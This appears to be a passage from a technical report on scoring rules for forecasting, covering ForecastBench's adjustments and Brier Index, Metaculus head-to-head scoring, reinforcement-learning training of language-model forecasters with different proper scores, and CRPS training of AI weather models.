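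Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "market" questions from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where the betting price or the crowd's combined forecast serves as a probability. The other half are "dataset" questions, which the institute generates from templates and databases, such as whether armed conflict in a region will increase by a certain date. On the main leaderboard, developers may give their systems search tools or combine several models. Each prompt for a market question also includes the market's probability from ten days before the deadline.

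### Adjusting for difficulty

Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable. A system that happened to get many near-certain questions would look better than one that got many toss-ups. The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reconstructed the calculation for market questions from the benchmark's published code and data. If f is the forecast, m the market price on the day the forecast was due and o the outcome, the adjusted score is

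(f − o)² − (m − o)².

A negative average means the forecaster beat the market. The market's error does not depend on the forecaster's report, so subtracting it leaves the best report unchanged and the adjusted score is still strictly proper. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's general error, a question's difficulty and chance.

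The superforecasters gave their forecasts once, in July 2024. On the 57 of their market questions that had resolved by August 2026, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. The difference, −0.0173, is their adjusted score. To put it on a more familiar scale, the institute adds the market's average squared error over all market questions in the benchmark, which was then 0.0769. The result, 0.0596, is an estimate of how the superforecasters would have scored on all those questions.

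In the institute's simulations, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true order of skill, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score. The adjustment can still favour some entrants, because the average forecaster does better relative to the market on questions that are hard for the market. Dominus estimated that this effect changes the superforecasters' adjusted score by only 0.0006.

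### The Brier Index

An average Brier score of 0.086 is hard to interpret because its units are squared probabilities. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed the Brier Index, for which higher is better:

Brier Index = (1 − √(average Brier score)) × 100%.

A perfect forecaster gets 100%, one who always says 50% gets 50%, and one who is always certain and always wrong gets 0%. When the institute adopted the index, the superforecasters' score of 0.086 became 70.6% and the best AI systems' score of 0.103 became 67.9%. The index is not the percentage of correct answers, since a forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that does not is on the right side of 50% every time but gets an index of 51%.

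Kučinskas and colleagues originally reasoned that the index must be strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader replied that for a single question the index is 100 × (1 − |f − o|), so maximizing it means minimizing absolute error. As the background section showed, the best report under absolute error is 0 for any event less likely than not. The Forecasting Research Institute withdrew the claim in an addendum published on 5 March 2026, but argued that the distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows. With ten independent questions, each about an event with a 70% chance, the best forecast was already very close to 70%.

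The size of the distortion depends on the forecaster's errors elsewhere. Take an event with a 10% chance, and let T be the total squared error on all the other questions, which we treat as fixed. The number of questions only rescales the result, so the forecaster should choose the report r that minimises

0.1 × √(T + (1 − r)²) + 0.9 × √(T + r²).

Setting the slope to zero gives

r/(1 − r) = (1/9) × √((T + r²)/(T + (1 − r)²)).

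The left side is the forecaster's stated odds, and 1/9 is the true odds. The square root is less than 1 whenever r is below one half, so the best report always understates the risk.

| Total squared error on the other questions | Best report for a 10% risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 7.6% |
| 10 | 9.7% |
| 50 | 9.9% |

The incentive to understate rare events arises because the square root rises steeply at first and then flattens. A large squared error is therefore penalized less than it would be under the Brier score, and a forecaster who understates a rare event risks a large error. When T is large, the curve is nearly straight over the range that one question can affect, and the incentive nearly disappears. A system that answers 500 questions with an average Brier score of 0.1 has a T of about 50, so the index gives ForecastBench's entrants almost no reason to misreport.

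The same reassurance would not hold for a benchmark of rare harms, because T can stay small even with many questions. Suppose there are 100 independent events, each with a 1% chance. Forecasting 1% for all of them gives an expected index of 91.9%, while forecasting 0 for all of them gives 92.3%, the highest possible. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case forecasting 0 scores 100% and forecasting 1% scores 99%. That advantage outweighs the slightly lower score when at least one event happens. With 1,000 such events, the best forecast for each rises to about 0.95%.

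The order of the calculation matters even more. Suppose 100 questions are each about an event with a 10% chance of happening, and ten of the events happen.

| Forecast for every question | Average Brier score | Index of the average | Average of 100 separate indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 | 70.0% | 82% |
| 0% | 0.100 | 68.4% | 90% |

Averaging the Brier scores before transforming them preserves the advantage of honest forecasting. Transforming each question's score first amounts to scoring by absolute error, however many questions there are. ForecastBench averages first, so its rankings by index and by Brier score are identical, according to the addendum.

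The index does change the differences between scores, however. Kučinskas and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models' results over time to estimate when AI would match superforecasters. The estimate was March 2027 with the Brier score and May 2027 with the index. This shift came entirely from the choice of scale, but it is minor because both estimates had uncertainty ranges of about two years.

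A contest for first place creates another incentive to misreport, which even a strictly proper score does not remove. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system forecasting the politics and economics of 2025 in September 2024, when many answers depended on who would win the US presidential election. An honest system would average over both outcomes. A system that assumed one winner and answered accordingly would have a worse expected score but a better chance of finishing first. Paleka and colleagues note that it is unclear whether models do this. But an evaluator who picks the best of many systems may pick an overconfident one that was lucky, even if no system misreported on purpose. They suggest testing systems over several separate periods, so that one lucky assumption cannot decide the result.

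### Rare questions carry little weight

Even with honest forecasts, the average Brier score is a weak measure of skill on rare events. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for a coin flip, 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance and 0.001 for one with a 0.1% chance. Better knowledge can lower the expected score per question by at most this amount, since the best possible score is 0.

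Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster knows exactly which rare events will happen but says 50% for every coin flip. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but has lowered its Brier score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, which a forecaster would get by correctly sorting them into those with an 82% chance and those with an 18% chance. The table adds the Brier Index and the log score, for which lower is better.

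| Forecaster | Brier score | Brier Index | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for every question | 0.149 | 61.4% | 0.446 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.125 | 64.6% | 0.347 |
| Better on coin flips | 0.099 | 68.6% | 0.338 |

The forecaster who foresees every rare event does clearly worse than the coin-flip specialist under the Brier score. The two are almost tied under the log score, because it gives more weight to differences among small probabilities. At a base rate well below 5%, the coin-flip specialist would win clearly under both scores.

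Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 1. Subtracting the market's error from a forecaster's does not give these questions more weight, because a forecaster who beats the market on them can gain at most the market's own small error. A good overall index is therefore weak evidence that a system can estimate the chance of a rare disaster.

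Paleka and colleagues recommend that evaluators report at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, but they also show that when labels are noisy, a forecaster can get a better log score by understating or overstating a probability. Anyone who wants to use a system for rare risks would also need to score the low-probability questions separately, and to have enough of them that some of the events happen.

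### Copying the market price

A system can do fairly well on market questions by repeating the price in its prompt. The institute reported that forecasts from GPT-4.5, its top-ranked model in October 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts the model was shown and were identical to them on 26 of 122 questions. Paleka and colleagues had argued that benchmarks should measure how much a system adds to the crowd's forecast. The difficulty adjustment for market questions now does this, because anyone who submits the due-date price gets an adjusted score of 0.

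The published index does not show that zero point. Dominus calculated where it lay on 11 August 2026. Copying the price in the prompt would have given an index of about 70.9%, and copying the newer price from the due date about 72.3%. The superforecasters had 75.6%, and the best AI system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, had 76.6%. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 were at or below 70.9%. Without the price in the prompt, the institute's own test runs had a median index of 51.5%, close to the score for always answering 50%. With the price, the median was 68.1%, so these models would have done better by copying it exactly.

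Dominus also tested 527 entries individually and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did significantly better, and Dominus argues that the uncorrected tests are fair because others had singled out these two beforehand. Dominus overstates the result by saying that the 442 lost to the older price they were shown. The test used the due-date price, which reflected ten more days of news. Still, most entries also scored below the older price.

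The index also moves when nobody's forecasts change. After the adjustment, the institute adds back the market's average error on all resolved questions, which rose by 37% between April and August 2026. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3% to 75.6% over the same period, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173. Everyone gets the same addition, so the ranking on a given day is unaffected, but comparisons across dates and ratios between scores are misleading. In April, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, calculated in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With the same adjusted scores and August's addition, it would have been about a third larger.

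Dominus recommends publishing the adjusted score and marking on the leaderboard the score a system would get by copying the market price. This seems right, since 0 would then mean "no better than the market" on every date. The institute had already disclosed the adjustment and the advantage of having the price, and it also publishes a leaderboard that excludes systems given the price.

### Are the humans a fair comparison?

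In July 2026 the institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, for which the p-value was 0.41, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these questions a better test of human-like judgement because they often concern novel events.

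Good Judgment's main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier research had found that teams do better. Good Judgment adds that many market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data questions. It also asks whether the leading systems forecast independently or merely collect market prices, citing a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market.

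The institute had acknowledged in its announcement that the comparison grows less reliable as the human forecasts age. The difficulty adjustment compares each side with the market on the questions that side answered, so it is valid only if markets were as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. Checking this requires new human forecasts, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

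The complaint about copying is weaker against the leading system, Cassi's, than against the rest. It was about four points above the line for the due-date price, so copying that price cannot explain its score. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some cited them in their explanations.

Humans can sometimes beat the market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 races. The figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, but the superforecasters scored better either way. Sixteen races on one night are weak evidence, because a national swing affects them all.

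### Metaculus's head-to-head score

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids several of these problems by having humans and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions. Metaculus (2026) relaunched its AI forecasting tournaments in February as FutureEval. Each season, a team of ten "Pro" forecasters, chosen for their records on the platform, answers a random sample of the bots' questions. In spring 2026 the sample had 99 questions. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts, and the bot team consisted of the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so no bot could be selected because of luck on the shared ones.

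Let b be the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened and h the probability that the Pro team gave to it. The head-to-head score is

100 × ln(b/h).

The score is the difference between the two teams' log scores, multiplied by 100, and is positive when the bots did better. A bot cannot influence h, so it gets its best average score by reporting its true probability. The score also requires no estimate of difficulty, because a hard question is hard for both teams.

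The logarithm heavily penalizes understating a risk. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, the Pros say 10% and the bots say 1%. Relative to the Pros, the bots lose 230 points if the event happens and gain 9.5 if it does not, an average loss of about 14 points. But the score is noisy. On 99 questions, that one miss would lower the bots' average by 2.3 points, more than the gap between the teams in spring 2026.

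To protect the score against extreme forecasts, Metaculus rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range. This also lets bots avoid the enormous penalties their worst answers would otherwise receive. Some developers raised their scores without forecasting better. When a question treated a whole-number quantity, such as aircraft deliveries, as continuous, they put all the probability in narrow spikes at the whole numbers. The Pros, who drew their forecasts on a screen, could not easily do the same. Metaculus converts such questions to a discrete format when it finds them.

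The bots' average score was −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. It then rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of −20 means that the Pros gave, on a geometric average, about 22% more probability to what happened than the bots did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% more. The summer gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individual Pros still took the top four places in a combined ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

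By late 2026, the best AI systems matched the Pros on FutureEval and the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts on ForecastBench. In September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The newsletter Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, cautions that Cup results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI equal to or better than the top humans on traditional questions, but notes that in a test about a year earlier, AI systems were significantly worse at conditional ones, such as how likely a crash is if a certain party wins.

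Two sides can also score equally while making the same error. Alexander writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Alexander's examples include a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. If the bots and the Pros had both said 5% on FutureEval, the head-to-head score for that question would have been 0 whatever happened.

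## One language model trained with five proper scores

ForecastBench and FutureEval score finished forecasters, but a developer can also use a score as the reward in training. Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of proper score matters in training. They trained the same language model five times, changing only the score. The five forecasters were fairly close in overall accuracy but made different kinds of error.

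The model was GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI has published. The researchers generated 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, and kept 965 for testing. One question was whether US consumer price inflation would be at least 4% in the March 2026 report. The model read summaries of news articles published before a cutoff date, and the answers came from later articles. The answer was yes for 27.0% of the 7,076 training questions and 28.5% of the test questions.

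The training used reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, each ending in a probability, and the answers that earn higher rewards become more likely. Each run had 200 steps with a batch size of 32, so the model saw at most 6,400 questions.

### The five rewards

Training maximizes reward, so the Brier and log scores have their signs reversed. The third reward, the spherical score, is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, divided by √(r² + (1 − r)²), where r is the forecast.

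The other two come from the beta family, which builds scores from weights over decision thresholds, as in the section on medical models. The weight at threshold t is proportional to

t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1).

Setting α and β to 1 weights all thresholds equally, which gives the Brier score. Turtel and colleagues used Beta(2,8), whose weight peaks at a threshold of 12.5%, and Beta(8,8), whose weight is concentrated around 50%. The spherical score can also be written as a weighting of thresholds, with 2.8 times as much weight at 50% as at 0% or 100%.

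The table shows how each reward divides its weight. It covers thresholds from 0.1% to 99.9%, the range of forecasts that the experiment allowed.

| Reward | Thresholds of 0.1–1% | 1–10% | 10–90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 17% | 17% | 32% |
| Brier | 0.9% | 9% | 80% |
| Spherical | 0.5% | 5% | 88% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.3% | 22% | 77% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0% | 0.003% | more than 99.9% |

Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, but it gives less weight than the Brier score does to thresholds below about 1.6%, so it would be a poor choice for harms with a chance of 1 in 1,000. Beta(8,8) barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 10%.

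### Rewarding a forecast relative to other forecasts

For each question, the model writes eight answers. The training method scores each one and subtracts the average score of the eight:

advantage of an answer = its reward − average reward of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Subtracting the average reward removes the effect of the question's difficulty. If the outcome is very surprising, all eight answers get poor rewards, but the least wrong ones still have a positive advantage.

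The usual version of this method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues left out this rescaling because it can remove a proper score's incentive for honest estimates. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the model writes two answers, one with an estimate of 1% and the other 10%. The table gives the advantage of the 1% answer under the Brier reward.

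| Advantage of the 1% answer | Event does not happen (90%) | Event happens (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without rescaling | +0.005 | −0.085 | −0.004 |
| With rescaling | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

Without rescaling, the rare large loss outweighs the frequent small gains, so training favours the honest answer. Rescaling makes every question count as one win or one loss, and the 1% answer wins nine times out of ten. This creates the same incentive as absolute error, so training pushes the model's estimates towards 0.

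*AlphaBet* proves a more general result for large groups of answers. Rescaled training aims at a distorted probability, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs. For a yes-or-no question, suppose the model's answers cluster tightly around one forecast. Under any of the usual proper scores, the formula then reduces to

target odds = true odds × stated odds.

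A model that correctly forecasts 10% (odds of 1 to 9) is therefore pulled towards 1.2% (odds of 1 to 81). As its forecasts fall, the target falls too, so they keep falling towards 0.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed this slide in an experiment with 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of yes answers. Rescaled training with a log reward pushed the forecast to the minimum of 1% in every category with a rate below one half, and to the maximum of 99% in every category above it. The expected calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without rescaling. They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with rescaling and 0.036 without. Accuracy was almost the same, at 0.67 and 0.68, so a developer who checked only accuracy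 would have missed the problem.

### Results on the test questions

Each model answered each of the 965 test questions five times. Lower is better in every column except AUROC. The last column is the average answer length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Trained with | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUROC | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.0434 | 0.741 | 454 |
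| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.0568 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.0538 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.0449 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.0954 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.1099 | 0.725 | 663 |

For comparison, a forecaster who gave every question a 28.5% probability would have a Brier score of 0.204 and a log score of 0.598. All five rewards improved the Brier score significantly, although the evidence is weakest for Beta(8,8). Four of the trained models have Brier scores within about 0.003 of each other, and the best two differ by 0.0005.

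The ranking also depends on how the five answers are used. With only one answer per question, the model trained with Beta(2,8) had the best Brier score, log score and calibration error. With the median of the five answers, the Brier-trained model had the best Brier and log scores.

Turtel and colleagues evaluated all the models with all five scores. Only the models trained with log and Brier did best on the score they were trained with. The model trained with Beta(8,8) did worse on that score than each of the other four trained models. The researchers used the same learning rate and other settings for every reward, so Beta(8,8) might do better with settings chosen for it. But a developer who cares about one particular score can't assume that training on it gives the best result.

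The main comparison used one training run per reward, and chance differences between runs can be large. Turtel and colleagues therefore repeated the log and Brier conditions three times each, with different random seeds.

| Average of three runs | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-trained | 0.1651 | 0.513 | 0.0426 | 0.740 |
| Brier-trained | 0.1662 | 0.524 | 0.0655 | 0.740 |

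The log-trained model now had the better Brier score, and the Brier-trained model's advantage in AUROC disappeared. The Brier scores of the three Brier-trained runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a spread about four times the gap between the two models' averages. This experiment therefore doesn't show that either reward produces more accurate forecasts. The evidence that the log reward gives better calibration is somewhat stronger, but the worst log-trained run (0.0632) was worse calibrated than the best Brier-trained one (0.0589).

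### Bias, information and noise

Models with similar scores can make different errors. To separate these errors, Turtel and colleagues used a method that Satopää, Tetlock and others published in 2021. It fits a statistical model to the forecasts and outcomes and splits the difference in expected Brier score into three parts. Bias is a general tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the variation in forecasts that tracks what will happen, and noise is the rest of the variation.

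The table shows how much each part contributed to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's estimated Brier score. A negative number means training made that part worse.

| Trained with | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 | 9.95 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 | 9.89 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 | 8.13 |
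| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 | 8.89 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 | 5.84 |

The log and Brier rewards gave almost the same total improvement, but the log-trained model gained more from reduced noise and the Brier-trained model more from added information. This difference persisted when training was repeated three times with each reward. The Brier-trained models had more information, while the log-trained models had less bias and noise. This is the best evidence in the study that the choice of reward affects how a model forecasts.

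Taking the mean or median of several answers reduces noise but cannot add information that none of the answers contain. In the main comparison, using the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained model's score by 0.0038 and the log-trained model's by 0.0026. Someone who can collect several answers per question might therefore prefer the Brier-trained model, while someone who acts on a single answer might prefer the log-trained one.

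Reduced bias was the largest part of the improvement for every reward. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, which suits a set of questions where only about 28% of the answers are yes. The training and test questions came from the same process and had nearly the same base rate, so part of the gain may come from learning that rate and might not carry over to questions about rare harms. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration under changed conditions among the problems that still need work.

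### Why the same ideal answer can teach different habits

All five rewards would lead to the same forecasts given enough data and training and a model able to represent the true probabilities. Before that point, the forecasts can differ a lot because the training signal depends on how much the rewards for competing answers differ.

Suppose an event happens. Under the log reward, forecasts of 1% and 5% differ in reward by 1.61, about four times the 0.41 difference between forecasts of 40% and 60%. Under the Brier reward, forecasts of 1% and 5% differ by 0.08, less than half the 0.20 difference between forecasts of 40% and 60%. Under Beta(8,8), forecasts of 1% and 5% differ by less than a millionth. The log reward therefore gives a large reward for correcting errors among low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) gives almost none.

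A model with limited training improves most where these gaps are largest and may keep its errors elsewhere. This would explain why the Beta(8,8) model was by far the worst calibrated, since many of the test questions deserved a low probability. It cannot be the whole explanation, because that model also did badly on its own score. Turtel and colleagues suggest that the different training signals caused the different habits, but they did not run an experiment to isolate this cause.

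Large gaps can also cause problems. A model trained with the log reward gets a very strong signal whenever an unlikely event happens, and a few such events can dominate a training step. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post with the forecasting company Mantic, describes training the same GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. Mantic found training more stable with the Brier reward than with the log reward, and suggested this was because the Brier score is bounded. The post gives no figures for the comparison. Turtel and colleagues had no such trouble with the log reward, perhaps because they capped the penalty.

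### Risks below 1 in 1,000

Turtel and colleagues raised every forecast below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowered every forecast above 99.9% to 99.9% before computing the reward. Without these limits, a single log reward of minus infinity would make its group's average useless. With them, the worst log reward for a readable forecast is −6.9.

The limit also means that forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million get the same reward, whatever happens. Under the log reward, a model that forecast 1 in a million for a 1-in-1,000 risk would lose about 0.006 per question on average without the limit, but loses nothing with it. All five rewards are still proper, but not strictly proper for risks below 0.1%, where every report between 0 and 0.1% is equally good.

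A slightly different limit is worse. For its log-reward experiments, *AlphaBet* limited only the probability given to the outcome that occurred:

reward = ln(max(probability given to what happened, 0.001)).

Suppose a model lowers its forecast of a harm from 0.1% to 0. If the harm happens, the reward is still −6.9. If it doesn't, the reward is slightly higher, because the model gave that outcome more probability. The paper proves that for any risk below 0.1%, reporting 0 has a higher expected reward than reporting the true risk.

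The limit also distorts reports of risks above 0.1%. For a risk p, the expected penalty is 6.91p for a report of 0 and about p(1 − ln p) for an honest report, so reporting 0 is better whenever p is below about 0.27%, or 1 in 370. With a tighter limit that kept the reward from falling below −5, reporting 0 would be best for every risk below about 1.8%. The main models in *AlphaBet* used the Brier reward, which is already bounded and needs no such limit.

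Removing the limit would restore the incentive, but that alone would not teach a model to estimate tiny risks. If 1,000 training questions were about harms with a 1-in-1,000 chance, we would expect only one of those harms to happen, so the model would have roughly one event from which to learn the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million.

### Other forecasters trained by reinforcement learning

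Several other groups have trained forecasters in this way, but few have compared scores. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3 models to give an answer and state their confidence in it. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate each team's chance of winning during American football games. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) trained small models mainly to match Polymarket prices.

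| Work | Reward | Alternatives tried |
|---|---|---|
| *AlphaBet* | Brier score over all possible outcomes | Log score, and both scores with and without rescaling |
| Thinking Machines | Brier score | Log score, without published figures |
| *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* | Brier score for the stated confidence, plus a bonus for a correct answer | Other reward functions, on a small validation set |
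| Singh and colleagues | Based on how often teams won from similar positions in past games | The result of the single game |
| Levy | Log or squared error, mainly against market prices | The actual outcomes |

The bonus for a correct answer doesn't encourage the model to overstate its confidence. In the formula that *AlphaBet* gives and reused to train a comparison model, a correct answer with stated confidence u earns 2 − (1 − u)², and a wrong one earns −u². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at u = p, because the bonus depends only on whether the answer is right. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p + p², which increases with p, so the model does best by naming the most likely answer.

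*AlphaBet* is the closest check on Turtel and colleagues' comparison. It trained another open-weight model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 1,028 Polymarket events. The model searched a news archive by itself and made forecasts on several dates before each event was settled. Many questions had more than two possible outcomes, so the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the outcomes and can be as high as 2.

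| Reward | Brier score with rescaling | Brier score without rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Without rescaling, the Brier reward did slightly better than the log reward on both the log score and the Brier score. The paper did not test whether the difference of 0.014 was statistically significant, and in repeated runs by Turtel and colleagues the log reward had the slight advantage. Removing the rescaling had a much larger effect than the choice of reward, about 0.09 under either one. Training on several forecast dates per event instead of one also had a larger effect, improving the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626. These results suggest that a developer choosing between the Brier and log rewards should first make sure that the training method preserves their incentives.

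Experiments by Levy and by Singh and colleagues changed what the forecast is scored against. A single outcome is a noisy guide to a probability, because a correct forecast of 10% looks wrong whenever the event happens. Singh and colleagues found that training on single outcomes failed in their setting, partly because it damaged the model's written reasoning. Their model learned well from past win rates and became as well calibrated as the betting market, but they also had to stop the training from directly changing the reasoning.

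Levy's models trained on actual outcomes ended up answering 50% to everything. Those trained on market prices did much better, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, came closer to the market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Levy blamed the noise in single outcomes, but added a note in October 2026 regretting the use of rescaling, which weakens the results for training on outcomes. Turtel and colleagues trained successfully on single outcomes without rescaling, so noise alone does not prevent learning, at least with a larger model and thousands of questions.

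Win rates and market prices both reduce the noise, but they depend on information that developers often lack for rare harms. Football win rates can draw on many past games with similar positions, and Levy used the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. A new kind of harm has no comparable record, and a market price for it would be only as good as the traders' estimates.

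## AI weather models: squared error, averages and extremes

Most work on training language models to forecast is still experimental, but weather agencies already use AI models, whose forecasts have improved with better training scores. Traditional forecasts come from supercomputers that solve the equations of atmospheric physics. AI models learn from past weather instead and run much faster. The first successful ones were trained to minimise squared error, and their forecasts were accurate on average but blurred storms and understated extremes. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and Google DeepMind have since trained models on a proper score that assesses the whole forecast distribution, which largely removed the blur.

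### Why squared error blurs storms

Google DeepMind's GraphCast (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours earlier. It then feeds its predictions back in until it reaches ten days. The developers trained it on 39 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather, to minimise squared error over up to twelve steps (three days). GraphCast had a smaller error than HRES, ECMWF's leading single physics-based forecast, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks).

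To see what squared error encourages, suppose a storm will drop 100 mm of rain on one of three towns, each equally likely. The table shows the total error across the three towns, averaged over the storm's possible locations.

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| No rain in any town | 10,000 | 100 |
| 33 mm in every town | 6,667 | 133 |
| 100 mm in one town, none in the others | 13,333 | 133 |

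The best forecast under squared error is moderate rain in all three towns, which cannot happen. With that forecast, a flood warning triggered at 50 mm would never go out. The only forecast with a realistic storm has the worst squared error, because squared error penalizes a misplaced storm twice, once in the town that stays dry and once in the town that floods. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

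Lam and colleagues acknowledge that GraphCast's training objective encourages it to express uncertainty by blurring its forecasts. Training over more steps improved its long-range scores but made the forecasts blurrier. The physics equations behind HRES do not blur, so the researchers tested whether blurring alone explained GraphCast's lower error. They fitted the best possible blurring filter to each model's forecasts, and GraphCast still had the smaller error on 88% of the combinations of weather variable, pressure level and lead time. GraphCast therefore had better information about the weather, even though its maps were less realistic.

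Absolute error does not solve the problem. In the table it favours "no rain" in every town, although one of them is certain to flood. This is because absolute error favours the median, which is zero wherever the chance of rain is below one half, however heavy the rain might be. Squared error favours the mean, which is above zero wherever rain is possible, so forecasts that minimise it tend to spread light rain too widely.

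### The continuous ranked probability score

A model can avoid choosing between the mean and the median by producing many possible forecasts, called an ensemble. In the example, a good ensemble would put the storm over each town in a third of its forecasts. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates such a forecast. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution and y is the outcome, then

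CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome. The second, which is subtracted to reward spread, is half the average distance between two draws from the forecast. A single-number forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is the absolute error.

In one of the three towns, the true chance of 100 mm is p = 1/3, and a share q of the ensemble has the storm there. The expected distance from a random ensemble member to the outcome is 100 × [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q], and half the expected distance between two random members is 100 × q(1 − q).

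| Share of ensemble with the storm | Distance to outcome | Credit for spread | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 |
| 1/6 | 38.9 | 13.9 | 25.0 |
| 1/3 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 1/2 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 |

The average distance to the outcome is smallest when no draw includes the storm. Subtracting half the average distance between draws, as a credit for spread, makes the honest share of one third score best. Subtracting the full distance would make 42% the best share. With the factor of one half, the expected CRPS is 100 × [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)], where q is the share of draws with the storm and p is the storm's probability. This is 100 times the expected Brier score. For a quantity with many possible values, the CRPS is the Brier score for "the outcome will be above z", added up over every level z.

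Developers have to estimate the CRPS from a few forecasts, and how they do so matters for rare events. For an ensemble of M forecasts, the "fair" version averages the distance between members over the M(M − 1) ordered pairs of different members. The ordinary version divides the same total by M², so it rewards spread too little. With two members at a time, which is common in training, a model trained on the ordinary version would score best by forecasting an event of probability p in a share 2p − ½ of its forecasts. An event with a one-third chance would appear in one sixth of forecasts, and an event with a chance below 25% would appear in none.

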